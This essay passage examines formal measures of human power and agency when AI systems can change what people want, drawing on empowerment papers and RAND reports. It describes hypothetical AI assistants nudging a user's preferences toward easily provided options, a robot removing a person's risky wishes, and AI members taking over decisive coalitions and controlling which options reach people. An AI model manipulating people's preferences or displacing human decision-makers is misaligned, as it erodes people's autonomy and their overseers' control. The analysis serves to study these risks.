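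Monitoring a real service could miss changes in preferences in the same way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest estimating how much power users retain by comparing how often users attain the goals they pursue with how often they would by chance. If every user came to want beaches instead of museums, and the assistant booked beaches as reliably as it had booked museums, both rates could stay the same.

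One response is to give more weight to the goals that Nina probably has now. The 2026 paper suggests this as a middle ground between a purely empowering robot and an ordinary assistant. But it restores the assistant's incentive to make her want what it can easily provide. Suppose the assistant can always arrange a beach holiday but manages a museum holiday only half the time. If museums have 90% of the weight, the weighted sum is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325. If the photographs reverse the weights, the sum becomes 0.925, and her measured power rises by about 1.5 bits.

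### Counting control over one's own wants

Another fix keeps equal weights but adds goals about the person's future preferences, much as reward functions can include preferences about preferences. A goal is a set of states, so if the state records what Nina wants, "still loving museums next year" can be a goal.

Nina's two holidays and her two possible preferences next year, museums or the beach, make four combinations. If she can bring about all four, her score is 2 bits. If the photographs will make her a beach lover whatever she does, she can bring about only two, and the score now falls to 1 bit. It would fall just as far if the assistant made her love of museums permanent.

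This version also gives a reason to treat the algebra teacher differently from the system that converts Bob. If the pupil can come to like algebra by working with the teacher, or keep her old tastes by declining, the teacher has added to her power. Bob has no such choice, since the system alone determines what he will want.

However, the capability formula assumes that a person keeps pursuing a goal until they attain it or events end. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise treat the goal as fixed within each period they analyse. This assumption can fail when the goal concerns the person's own future wants, because those wants may change before they attain it. Suppose the photographs return every week, and Nina has to mute them ten weeks in a row to keep her love of museums. She would succeed if she never wavered, so the formula gives her a capability of 1. But if each week brings a 10% chance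 that she starts to enjoy the photographs and stops muting them, she succeeds only 35% of the time. If she could certainly become a beach lover by trying, her control over next year's preference is then log₂(1 + 0.35²), or 0.17 bits, instead of 1.

To get the lower figure, the designer has to model how the person's goals change while she pursues them. That requires a law of preference change and an estimate of her current preferences, and the original metric was meant to avoid needing either.

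The repaired score also counts being persuaded by a good reason as a loss of control. If a friend gives Nina an argument against museums that she can't help accepting, her ability to keep her old preference falls just as it does with the photographs. The designer could add the aim of keeping a preference unless there is good reason to change it, but would then have to define "good reason".

The score also depends on how the designer lists the goals. If the designer counts 16 beach resorts separately and museums once, Nina's score starts at log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, and removing museums lowers it by only 0.09 bits. The designer could divide future preferences just as arbitrarily. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this risk of distortion and offer a version in which every state of the robot's world model is a goal. Nina's future wants would then count automatically if the model recorded them, but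 the score would still depend on how finely the model divided them.

Once the robot's model includes its ability to change what people want, the robot may use that ability. In another of the 2025 examples, a robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others, so the robot hands it over only if the person is extremely unlikely to take it. A robot that could remove the person's wish to take the pill could hand it over safely, and the extra option would increase the person's power. Many people would welcome that change, but the same reasoning would also favor removing a person's wish to climb mountains, or any other risky ambition that might cut short their future options.

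### Who decides in a group

Groups can also lose power over their decisions. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

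On a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of the ten is entirely human, though none is entirely AI. If AI systems replace a third member, they can decide everything without the humans.

Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people can lose agency: fewer humans take part in decisions, AI systems gain a say, or AI systems control which options reach the humans. At the end point of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

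These measures don't represent changes in what people want. If an AI system persuaded all five human members of the council to want a different budget, the same ten coalitions would remain decisive. Control of the agenda comes closest, but it works by changing the options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agency more broadly, as the capacity to "set and pursue" the other values people care about. The coalition measures cover only the pursuit of those values.

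He also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. That rate would fall if the system had led people to want what it recommends, but it would also fall if the recommendations improved. A council that saw fewer overrides would still have to find out which had happened.
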